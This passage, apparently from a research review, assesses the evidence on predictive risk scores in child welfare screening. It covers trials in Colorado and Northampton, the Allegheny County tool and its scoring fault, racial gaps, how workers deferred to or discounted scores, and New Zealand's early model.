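The table also undermines the first evaluation's measure, which treated an investigation as worthwhile if the county decided to provide services. By that measure, investigations had become much less worthwhile by 2020, although the families on the calls had higher scores than before. The more likely explanation is that the county had become less willing to open cases of any kind. Because the measure changes with agency policy, it is of little use for evaluating a screening tool over several years.

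Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share of neglect-type reports that staff screened in rose by about 2 percentage points. The rise came from children with the high-risk label, and children with lower scores became less likely to face an investigation. Among children who were investigated, the chance of a further screened-in report rose by 3.8 percentage points, and among those whose referrals were closed it fell by 2.8. They took this as a sign that screeners were sorting children better.

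That reading has a flaw, because screeners also used the tool on the later call. A child with a high score in March will usually have a high score in July, so the tool's default will usually be to recommend an investigation both times. The abuse reports support this objection, because the score had played no part in the first decision on those children, yet their chance of a later screened-in report rose by nearly as much.

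The gap in removals between Black and white children closed. Before the tool, the county removed 8.7% of investigated Black children and 7.3% of white children within 180 days. In the later period it removed 5.0% and 5.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, but some other racial gaps widened. The disruption of the pandemic and the three years between the two periods are reasons for caution about all of these results.

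### The racial gap in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied race over a longer period that ended before the pandemic, using 79,725 neglect-type referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change over time for referrals that included at least one Black child with the change over the same period for referrals that included white children and no Black children.

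Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. That gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points from about 6. In the simplest version of the calculation, the investigation rate for white families barely changed, so the gap narrowed mainly because screeners investigated a smaller share of Black families. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%.

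Most of the change came in high-risk referrals, which makes sense because the default there leaves screeners less room to treat families with the same score differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that screeners differed less from one another in how they treated Black and white families. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found no significant gain in consistency, but they measured it differently and had only 11 screeners.

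The design assumes that nothing else narrowed the gap after August 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and they controlled for who reported the family and why. For removals, they also used abuse reports from 2015 onwards as a comparison and found similar results. A county-wide effort to treat families more equally would probably show up in the abuse reports too. The researchers could not apply this check to screening decisions because staff screen in every abuse report.

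Rittenhouse and colleagues also conclude that the tool helped children of both races, since wrong investigations and missed cases both became rarer. This claim is weaker, because they judged whether an investigation was wrong or a case was missed by whether a court later removed the child. It also fits poorly with the first Stanford evaluation, which found no improvement in the results of investigations for Black children. Both studies may be right, since they used different measures and Rittenhouse and colleagues included version 2. There is good evidence that the racial gap narrowed, but it doesn't show whether the Black children whom screeners stopped investigating were safe.

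### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that a risk score can protect children comes from one of Colorado's largest counties. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children named in referrals made between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills are economists at Stockholm University and the University of Notre Dame, and a Princeton University research centre funded the project.

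Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to hear the caller's allegation, look up the family's history and agree on whether to investigate. When a family first came up during the trial, a computer assigned it at random to one of two groups. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, but saw no scores for the other. A family stayed in its group if it was reported again. In an earlier trial of a similar tool, Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised teams by the day, so a family could change groups between calls. That makes it harder to tell how the score affected any particular child.

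The model mainly used the family's past dealings with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Nobody had to look at the score, but the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it. Investigators did not have access to it.

Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records. They built a single harm index from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, visits for drug exposure, and emergency visits that better care might have prevented. They left out the first 30 days after the referral so that check-ups prompted by an investigation would not count as harm.

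Children in the score group did better on the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse off on the index than the rest. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the score group, at about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166 (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%.

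The researchers registered the six kinds of visit in advance but chose how to combine them later, and the main result depends on that choice. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, the weakest from a plain count of separate visits (p = 0.10). Children in the score group were also 60% less likely to fall into the worst 1% on the index, but that 1% is about 47 children, and the researchers had not registered the test.

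Two further findings make the result more believable. For 11% of the children in the score group, the tool was temporarily down when the team tried to use it, and those children did about as well as children in the group without scores. The teams also seem to have chosen which families to investigate better when they had the score. They investigated about 30% of families with or without it, but with it the share of investigated families in which the investigator found an injured child rose by 5 percentage points, from a base of 6%.

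The findings on inequality are much less certain. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children and children from poor families had worse scores on the harm index, and with the tool these gaps shrank by half or more. These changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills later traced it to an error in how a statistics program ran the test. They also found that, without the score, teams investigated low-scored Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scored children, and that this difference disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of these comparisons involve as few as 23.

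Based on the trial, the score probably helped children in this county. But the trial produced one borderline result over 17 months, and 92% of the county's residents are white, so another agency would need its own trial before expecting the same benefit.

### A trial during investigations

In Northampton County, supervisors saw a risk score during investigations, when deciding which cases needed closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation there of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score alongside the usual case records, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

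Fewer reports could mean that children were safer, but part of the fall could also be because neighbours no longer see children who are in foster care. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for this in Allegheny by excluding the time after a child left home. The extra placements are harder to interpret, because they show that supervisors took the score seriously but not whether the placements were necessary. Judging that would take a measure from outside the agency, like the hospital records in Colorado.

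### Mornings, afternoons and 121 counties

A technical fault created a natural experiment in another large county in the western United States. The county gave its screening teams a risk model in December 2021, but its case management system could display the score only in morning meetings. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this fault to estimate the score's effect. Their data were about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each pairing one child with one referral.

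The effects reported in trials and before-and-after studies are small. When the risk score was available, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the remaining cases to a gentler track that does not end in a formal finding against the parent. Decisions on high-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded after the first months.

The design cannot show that the score caused the difference between morning and afternoon meetings, because the county's data did not label meetings by time of day until after the launch in December 2021. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, but a similar difference may have existed for years. The two sessions also saw somewhat different referrals. Haim and Vaithianathan controlled for the supervisor and the date, which only partly solves the problem.

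Their paper is also inconsistent. The abstract reports that low-risk referrals were screened in less often, but a passage in the results attributes the overall effect to their being screened in more often. One table shows a lower chance of another referral within two years when the tool was used, but another table, for a smaller sample, shows a higher chance (56% against 51%). Supervisors chose when to open the score, so neither comparison shows what the tool caused. The finding that the effect was small is still credible, because Vaithianathan helped to build such models and had no reason to play it down.

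Eiermann's 2024 study covered 121 counties in eight states that had adopted models for use during investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise it as finding no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, narrower gaps between racial groups, and possibly more intervention with poor families. Eiermann estimated that adopting a model cut the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by about 1%, mostly among children at relatively low risk. That could mean fewer parents with an unjustified finding on their record, or more children whose maltreatment the agency failed to confirm, and county totals don't show which. Counties may also change their training or staffing when they adopt a model, which could affect the results.

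Such averages may also hide differences between places. According to the same summary, Parker and colleagues' 2022 study of several counties in one state found that agencies in some counties investigated more poor families after adopting a model, while in others the gaps narrowed.

### Why high scores changed decisions only in some places

The two trials seem to conflict. Northampton's supervisors acted more forcefully on the children with the highest scores. Early versions of the Colorado paper reported that teams with the tool investigated high-scored families less often than teams without it, and that some outcomes improved anyway. This suggested that scores could help children even when workers did the opposite of what the scores implied.

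The Colorado result has since disappeared. According to Grimon and Mills, the effect was small and only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and it came from 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings. Notes from those meetings show that the workers had not consulted the tool, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Without these children, a family's score has almost no relationship to its chance of an investigation, with or without the tool. Leaving them out is reasonable, but trial researchers normally avoid changing the sample after seeing the results, and the main finding on harm is close enough to the usual threshold that such a choice could affect whether it is statistically significant.

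A smaller difference remains. High scores led to more placements in Northampton but no change in investigations in Colorado. Placements and investigations are separate outcomes, and only 2% of the children in the Colorado trial went into foster care, so it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in placements.

One explanation is that the two agencies used the score at different points. At screening, the law directs attention to the caller's allegation. A family with a long history and a trivial new complaint may score 20 without giving the agency legal grounds to visit, while a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history. A supervisor has more options during an investigation. A Michigan study that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation. In it, Baron and others traced at most 19% of the unwarranted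 racial gap in foster care to call screeners, which leaves most of the gap to later decisions.

The timing cannot be the whole answer, however, as the other studies show.

| Study | How workers met the score | What changed for children with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, second evaluation | At screening, with investigation as the default | Many more investigations |
| Grimon and Mills | At screening, optional, in a team meeting | No clear change in investigations |
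| Haim and Vaithianathan | At screening, optional, in morning meetings | No clear change in investigations |
| Baron and colleagues | During investigations, with the case records | More placements and services |
| Eiermann | During investigations, in 121 counties | Little; the effects were mostly on low-risk children |

Timing doesn't appear to be decisive. Allegheny and Colorado used their models at the same stage, but Allegheny's screeners investigated far more of the high-scored children. The obvious difference between them is Allegheny's high-risk default. Eiermann's counties used their models at the same stage as Northampton did, but most of the change was at the other end of the scale.

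Grimon and Mills offer another explanation, based on information that workers have and the model lacks. They suggest that the score spared teams the tedious work of summarising a family's history and left them free to think about the new allegation. Notes from teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 points more often, and used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

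This account of how the Colorado teams improved is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When the researchers used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score, the AUC was about 0.55, little better than chance. They also concede that the score, whatever its value, may have worked partly as a reminder to look at the family's history.

Outside knowledge also does not explain why the two counties differ. Northampton's supervisors were more responsive to the score, even though they had an investigation in progress and the full case records. If workers who know more about a family are less inclined to follow a score, these supervisors should have been less responsive.

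A simpler explanation fits both trials, which is that the score's effect depends on what the person who sees it can do. Many high-scored children in Colorado already had open cases, and within the past year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score. The team would often have learned nothing new from another investigation. A supervisor with such a child's case already open can offer services or ask a court for a placement, either of which may be new to the family. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A trial could do so by giving the score to screeners for some families and to investigators for others.

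### What the studies could not measure

None of the studies followed children for long after workers first saw a score. In Allegheny, the researchers counted removals within three months or 180 days. In the Colorado trial, the hospital records end in June 2022, three months after the last referral and 20 months after the first. The county then made the tool available for every family. Without a comparison group, the trial can no longer show whether the children in the score group are better off at 18.

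The effects seem to fade. Accuracy in Allegheny fell back after launch, and the effects that Haim and Vaithianathan found weakened within months. In Colorado, the benefit lasted through the first three quarters of the trial but was absent in the last, perhaps only because the hospital data covered the children from that quarter for so short a time. Workers may lose interest in a score, or they may learn from it and apply the lesson to every family. Either would shrink the measured effect, but the second would mean that the tool had improved their decisions more widely.

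The results also apply only to the model and rules that workers used at the time. In Colorado, the developers trained the model on referrals from 2010 to 2014. If the agency retrains it, the new version will not have been tested in a trial. An agency could test each new version by hiding the score from workers for a random share of families, but some children would then go without a tool the agency believes is useful.

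Studies that count new reports also miss harm that nobody reports. In Allegheny, a closed referral counts as a success if nobody calls again, even if that is because the only teacher who was worried about the child has moved to another school. In Colorado, reports from the police, who are fairly reliable, fell by 12.5% with the score in use, while reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%. Both changes could be chance, but they suggest that the result depends on who is calling. Hospital records capture some of the harm that callers miss, but less of the neglect.

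No study in this group measured deaths, but FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a paper from a US think tank, links predictive models in Los Angeles County to a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths and a fall of about 20% in repeat referrals. FREOPP's online summary of the paper attributes the same figures to Allegheny County. The second Stanford evaluation found a fall of about 5% in repeat reports in Allegheny, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were reluctant to attribute all of that fall to the tool.

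The researchers also treated a needless investigation as a sorting error and left the harm it does to the family out of their results. Even after the improvement in Allegheny, more than half of the investigated children had no case opened and no new report within 60 days. A stranger had questioned each of these children about their parents, often at school as well as at home. In Colorado, by contrast, families whose referrals the teams closed often never learned that anyone had called.

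Fear of another investigation could make a tool look better than it is, because parents may stop taking a child to the doctor and hospital records would then show fewer injuries. Grimon and Mills checked for this and found no significant drop in hospital visits overall, or in the less urgent visits that a frightened parent would skip first. The teams in their trial also investigated no more families with the score than without it. In a county where a score leads to more investigations, as Allegheny's high-risk label does, a researcher could not rule out this effect so easily and would have to ask the families.

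## How workers read the scores

The trials and before-and-after studies measured decisions, so they cannot show how workers understood the scores. A worker might follow a score without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. This leads to errors of omission, in which a worker closes a dangerous referral because the score is low, and errors of commission, in which a worker investigates a harmless referral because the score is high. The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a program make mistakes stop relying on it.

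If workers came to treat flags as facts, that would be automation bias. Agreement with the scores is weak evidence of this, because a worker who has read a family's file may reach the same view without the model. Allegheny County's screeners investigated high-scoring referrals more often than low-scoring ones even before they could see the scores. Cases in which the score was wrong are a better test.

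### When the scores were wrong

Allegheny's tool calculates each score live from the county's databases. For a long period after the 2016 launch, some queries wrongly returned zero, so a child with five earlier referrals could be scored as having none. Smaller errors arose when the facts of a case changed, for instance when staff revised which adult was the alleged perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with scores recalculated from the correct data.

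A later working paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 on which staff were free to decide. It found that 22% showed the correct score, 24% showed one that was too high and 53% showed one that was too low, though most of the errors were small. The errors mattered most for the "mandatory screen-in" label, which should have appeared whenever a child's foster care score was 18 or more.

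| Referrals, August 2016 to December 2017 | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have had the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have had the label | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the referrals that should have had the label appeared without it. Screeners would have closed many of these if they had relied on the screen, but the 2020 paper found that they did not rely on it. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated referrals that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

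*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault, so they were not deliberately correcting for it. A simpler explanation is that they could open the county's records, which were right. Suppose two families both have a score of 12, one because it has little history and the other because the software missed six earlier referrals. A screener who reads both files will worry more about the second family without suspecting that the score is wrong. The screeners' decisions are good evidence that they gave the file more weight than the score, but much weaker evidence that they could spot a wrong score if the file were thin or mistaken.

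The errors were also not random, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict them from other data. The under-scored families may therefore have been in more danger to begin with. The later paper supports this, because investigators offered services or reopened a case more often in these families than in similar ones with correct scores. The screeners' decisions therefore look sound, but the two groups of families differed, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

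Workers seem to find it harder to dismiss mistakes in the other direction, when the mandatory label appears in error. The 2020 paper reported that staff investigated 57% of these cases, against 66% of all labelled cases, and presented this as a sign that people can overrule a bad flag. The later paper reports only 41 such referrals, so the nine-point gap amounts to about four families. After adjustment for the allegation, the month and the screener, however, a mistaken label was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01), and those investigations led to services less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues now describe a slight tendency towards automation bias when the label appears.

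Screeners were also worse at discounting scores that were too high than at seeing past scores that were too low, so over-scored families were the most exposed to errors. At most levels of the scale, screeners investigated over-scored referrals about as often as correctly scored ones. One likely reason is that an under-scored family's file contains something alarming, while an over-scored family's file is uneventful, which may not seem like enough reason to close a call. Screeners may also fear missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit.

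### What screeners said they were doing

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the software decide. The researchers used county records from 2015 to 2018 to compare the decisions staff made while they had the tool with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the other cases.

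| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The software's rule alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

If staff had treated high scores as final, their gap would have moved towards 20 points, but it narrowed slightly. The cut-off of 15 is unfavourable to the software, since only one other cut-off between 10 and 20 gives it a wider gap. Even so, the staff's gap was narrower than the software's at every cut-off tested.

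A narrower gap does not prove that the staff's decisions were better for children. If decisions are judged by whether a child was later removed or soon reported again, the rule would have been right for 51.0% of children and the staff were right for 46.5%. The staff did better than the rule on children who scored 15 or more and worse on those who scored below 10. By this measure, most of the staff's extra mistakes came from investigating families with low scores.

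In July 2021 the researchers watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. One supervisor said "we're not making a decision based on what the computer says", and the researchers' observations were often consistent with that. A screener recommended investigating a mother of four whose referral scored 11, because the caller's claim of drug use added to an earlier truancy report and untreated dental problems. Another wanted to close a referral that scored 20, because the child was already in custody and a visit to the family would achieve nothing.

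Staff also looked for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent too drunk to look after a child, rather than signs of a later removal. Four screeners and a supervisor objected to using foster care as a stand-in for harm, and one of them pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the chance of removal. A screener can therefore fully believe a high score and still close the referral, because a likely removal in 18 months is not a reason to visit tonight. For this reason, counts of how often workers depart from a score do not measure their doubt in it.

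Some of the same staff read the labels as instructions. The screen showed low risk in green and high risk in red, and one screener wrongly believed of high-risk referrals that "we absolutely have to screen them in". Five screeners and a supervisor either did not know what a medium score meant or did not find it useful.

Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One screener said that being on welfare raised a family's score. But the county had removed benefit data from the model in 2018, and it has said that under version 1, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The screener could still be partly right, since other records in the model, such as public mental health care, are more common among poor families. But some screeners may have been correcting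 for an input the tool no longer used.

The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and by then the county had replaced the model and made the defaults stricter. The interviews are a good guide to how screeners thought in 2021 but can only suggest why the staff's gap was narrower in 2017.

### Newer and older screeners

Lingwei Cheng (not Hao-Fei Cheng, who led the interview study) and Chouldechova tested whether screeners who learned the job without a score trust their own judgment more, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They sorted Allegheny's 76 screeners into 11 seniors who had worked there before the tool, 16 juniors who had started after it, and 49 temporary staff.

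For similar allegations and families, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points when a senior screener took the call and about 1.1 when a junior did. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, that comes to about 15 points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors investigated more referrals at every score, but the difference shrank from about ten points at the bottom of the scale to four at the top.

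Newer staff followed the score more closely than seniors, but two other results suggest that they were not simply obeying it. Temporary staff, who used the tool least regularly, followed it no more closely than seniors. And when the displayed score was too low, juniors were as likely as seniors to investigate anyway. Juniors may have learned from the tool which facts about a family to worry about, so their own assessments would be closer to the tool's even when the displayed score was wrong. Supervisors may also have given the harder calls to seniors, which would weaken the link between the score and seniors' decisions for reasons unrelated to trust.

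Among the 1,494 referrals that showed the mandatory label, the score no longer had a detectable effect. This is what one would expect if staff were reacting to the label rather than the score, although the scores in this group covered only a narrow range, which makes an effect harder to detect.

The same study's tables on race suggest that the scores' influence grew. Between December 2016 and July 2018, each additional point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. From February to December 2019, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. The fault had been repaired by then, so screeners may have agreed with the scores more often because the scores were better. But version 2 was also in use, with its defaults for both high and low scores, and staff may have grown used to doing what the tool suggested. The data are not enough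 to separate these explanations.

The fault ended in December 2017 according to Cheng and colleagues, but in February 2019 according to Cheng and Chouldechova. The county's first impact evaluation covered referrals from December 2016 to May 2018, so most or all of them, depending on which date is right, came in while the tool was often showing the wrong score. The evaluation therefore measured the effect of the faulty display as well as of the model, and a working version might have done better or worse.

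### What teams said in meetings

Interviews depend on what workers remember and are willing to admit. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of screening meetings recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, during the earlier of the two Colorado trials. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. They looked up the family's history, read the report, and talked for about three minutes on average before reaching a view. Teams randomly assigned to the tool then opened the score and were supposed to take it into account.

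When a score matched the team's view, someone would remark that it "sounds about right" and the team moved on. The researchers did not see anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed people. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless because the team had to decide yes or no and an 8 or a 12 did not help.

Workers mostly explained away scores that contradicted their own judgment. They said that the model put too much weight on old events, that it was too sensitive to a parent's drinking, or that it could not account for what was in the new report. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another meeting, a worker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to stick with 8.

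Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did not use the new report and might miss things a worker knew, such as that a parent already had a drug counsellor. Others were guesses. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, for example, but this model did not use them. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials. As in Allegheny, workers adjusted for the tool's faults without reliably knowing what they were.

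The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to close an allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and reconsidered some cuts for which the person reporting them could not rule out abuse. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 on an allegation of sexual abuse and contacted colleagues already dealing with the family. Both changes look reasonable, since each team went back to the evidence after seeing the score.

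Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no link (a coefficient of -0.02, with a standard error of 0.04). They took this to confirm that the scores rarely changed workers' minds. But the test covered so few referrals that its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one Cheng and Chouldechova found among Allegheny's junior workers, so the transcripts are better evidence than the regression. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them. The tool was new as well, and workers who ignored the scores in the first months may come to use them years later.

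Cases where teams accept a score without question may matter more than the rare cases where a score changes their minds. A team that has just read about a family's 29 earlier contacts learns almost nothing new from a score of 19 calculated largely from those contacts. If the score makes the team more certain, the team has counted the same history twice. The transcripts show teams accepting such scores without comment, but not whether the scores made them more confident.

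### How a score could harden into a fact

Workers can mistake a score, which is a rank, for a probability. In Douglas County, a score of 20 meant a 35% chance that the child would be in foster care within two years, and scores below 9 meant less than a 5% chance. The screen showed these percentages next to the score, but the teams discussed only the score, which is evidence that they ignored the probabilities. Calling a 12 neutral is a mild form of this mistake, because 12 is near the middle of the scale but represents a chance far below half. Critics also worry that workers will read 19 out of 20 as a 95% chance of harm. This is plausible, but none of these studies asked workers what chance they thought a score represented.

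Labels that set a default have the most evidence of influencing workers, though that evidence is mixed. After Allegheny launched its tool, staff investigated 77% of the referrals that should have had the mandatory label, up from 65% of similar referrals before. They investigated 49% of the others, down from 61%. Most of the referrals that should have had the label never showed it, and staff investigated them just as often as those that did, so the label alone cannot explain the rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to families' histories in general. Labels shown in error are better evidence of deference, but there were only 41. Staff followed the county's later high-risk label 82% of the time, which is consistent with a stronger effect, though those referrals may also have warranted investigation more.

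A score could also pass from one file to another without its source, so that a later reader sees "high risk" and does not know that a program produced it. Nobody has traced a score through a case to see whether this happens. Allegheny makes it less likely by keeping the score from investigators, and some workers in Bristol refused to cite the scores in meetings. In Douglas County, the team that saw a score of 20 passed on its concerns about the child to colleagues. Those colleagues could not necessarily tell that the score had prompted the message, but the concerns came from a real report.

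The nearest evidence is about ratings that workers make themselves. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,000 cases from Washington State. Workers rated families on a checklist from 0 (no risk) to 5 and also wrote notes, which researchers on an earlier project had turned into separate ratings. The checklist and the notes often disagreed, even though the same worker usually completed both. Workers marked no risk on the checklist in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 25% of cases where the notes described medical evidence of sexual abuse. For children's ability to protect themselves, they marked moderate or high risk in 45% of cases where the notes showed none.

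These percentages measure disagreement, so they do not show which record was wrong, and both can be right. A worker might rate a case as high risk because someone sexually abused the child, and explain in the notes that the mother has since made the child safe. Anyone who later receives only the rating will learn about the danger but not that it has ended. This mattered because a rating of 3 or more led to a full investigation, while workers could handle a lower-rated case without meeting the child.

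The overall rating also depended on what the worker thought of the parents. The strongest predictor of a high rating was a poor mark for cooperation with the agency, and each step on that item raised the odds of a high rating by about half. Saxena and colleagues warn that developers now train models on ratings like these. A worker's irritation with a mother who would not open the door could then be used years later as data about her child. They show how the worker's opinion enters the record but do not trace it into a particular model or a later decision.

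Having to justify an override could discourage workers from disagreeing with the score. Under Allegheny's first version, a supervisor who closed a "mandatory" referral had to record a reason, while one who sent it for investigation did not. This made it easier to investigate a family unnecessarily than to close a case that needed investigation. The rule did not stop overrides. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors closed the referrals of 21% of the children labelled mandatory, while an earlier county count found that they closed 39% of labelled referrals. The figures differ partly because one is a share of children and the other a share of referrals. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score", which shows that the pressure can exist without a formal rule. Nobody has compared how often staff override a flag with and without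 having to explain themselves, so it is not known whether the requirement makes them more likely to defer to the score.

### What parents know

Parents usually can't tell whether a worker treated a score as a fact, because they rarely know there was one. Even the Bristol mother and the Pittsburgh father who challenged the authorities could not show that a score had affected their cases.

The main study of families' views is from 2019, and two of its researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped build Allegheny's tool. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it found that people's comfort with such tools depended on their general distrust of the child welfare system, and on whether and how agencies shared the risk information with workers and families. The study covers how people feel about the idea of a score. Parents could describe how a score changed the way someone treated their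 family only if they knew the score, and agencies seldom tell them.

### Were flags treated as facts?

If workers had treated scores as facts, their decisions should have followed certain patterns.

| If workers took scores as facts | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| A score that was too low would lead them to close the referral | Allegheny staff investigated these referrals more often than others with the same displayed score |
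| A wrong high-risk label would lead to needless investigations | It probably did, but there were only 41 cases |
| Their decisions would be as unequal as the software's | The racial gap was 9 points, against 20 for the software's rule |
| A surprising score would change a team's mind | Douglas County's recorded meetings contain two examples |
| They would not question a score that agreed with them | The Douglas County teams did not |

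The people who screened calls in these two counties in the tools' early years mostly did not defer to the scores. They used scores selectively, paid attention to the extremes and trusted the file more than the number. Workers deferred in narrower circumstances, when a label carried an instruction or a score confirmed what a team already thought. Northampton County's supervisors acted more forcefully on high scores, but a trial that compares outcomes cannot show whether they believed the scores or used them as a reason to look harder.

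There is much less evidence for more recent years. Except for the Douglas County transcripts, which come from the first months of a new tool, all these studies cover decisions made in 2019 or earlier. Since then, Allegheny has changed its model and its defaults, and its staff follow the high-risk label far more often. Child welfare workers in the United States have been in their jobs for less than two years on average, according to Saxena and colleagues. If Allegheny's hotline screeners are similar, hardly any of them today have done the job without a score. Nobody has tested whether these newer workers would notice a fault like the one in 2016.

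Researchers have mainly studied the people who knew most about the scores. The police officers who used Bristol's lists, and the investigators and teachers who might hear second-hand that a child is high risk, have less information to challenge a score. They are more likely to defer to it, but no study has examined whether they do.

An agency could measure how much workers defer to the score by recording each worker's recommendation before the score appears and again afterwards, then following what happened to the children whose recommendation changed. This would avoid showing workers false scores on purpose, which would be unethical. Douglas County's teams already reached a view before they opened the score, and Cheng and colleagues describe Allegheny's screeners as doing the same, so either county would need only one extra field on the form.

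## Why some agencies stopped and others carried on

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled an automated system, five of them in child protection. In half of the cases, officials doubted that the system worked. Protest or criticism from civil society groups contributed to 26 cancellations, press investigations to 24 and legal action to 19, often in combination.

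These counts probably exaggerate the influence of the press, because the researchers found many of their cases through news reports and experts' memories. They would seldom have found a system that an office stopped using without publicity. The list also leaves out every system that survived, so it can't be used to judge whether the cancelled ones were worse. Child welfare allows a rough comparison, because some of the same people worked on a model that New Zealand refused and on the one that Allegheny County still uses.

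### New Zealand's early model

In 2012 a University of Auckland team led by Rhema Vaithianathan built a model to find young children at risk of abuse or neglect. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein and the ethicist Tim Dare, who both later worked on the Allegheny project. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) describes how the model scored a child under two each time the family began a new period on welfare benefits, predicting whether social workers would confirm maltreatment by the child's fifth birthday. Its AUC was 0.76, the same figure that Allegheny's developers later reported for their removal models. The team asked for a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model, and for a slow, phased introduction.

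The government then studied a version that would cover about 94% of newborns. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), referring the 5% of children born in 2007 with the highest scores would have meant 3,114 referrals. Social workers confirmed maltreatment in 31% of these children by age five, and they made up 32% of all confirmed cases. The other 2,163 were false positives. The ministry relied on social workers' findings because physical abuse and hospital admissions for injury, which it also considered predicting, were too rare for a usable model. Outside researchers reviewed the study before the ministry finished it.

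Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, points out that accuracy fell between the two studies. Among the tenth of children with the highest scores, social workers confirmed maltreatment for 48% in the university's study and 25.5% in the ministry's. Most of that fall is probably due to a lower base rate. The university scored only children in families on benefits, 13% of whom had a confirmed finding, whereas the ministry scored nearly all newborns, of whom about 5% did. Keddell's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model learns from staff decisions, as the Allegheny model does with removals. Social workers confirm maltreatment in a small minority of reports and often disagree about the same facts.

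In November 2014 officials sent their plan for a live test to Anne Tolley, who had just become Minister for Social Development. They wanted to score all babies born in a year, about 60,000 according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), and follow them for two years. They would then have checked whether the predictions came true and whether health services had already identified the same children. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling*, a set of published questions and answers, states that families would have received only their normal services. An independent safety board could have required action in very high-risk cases.

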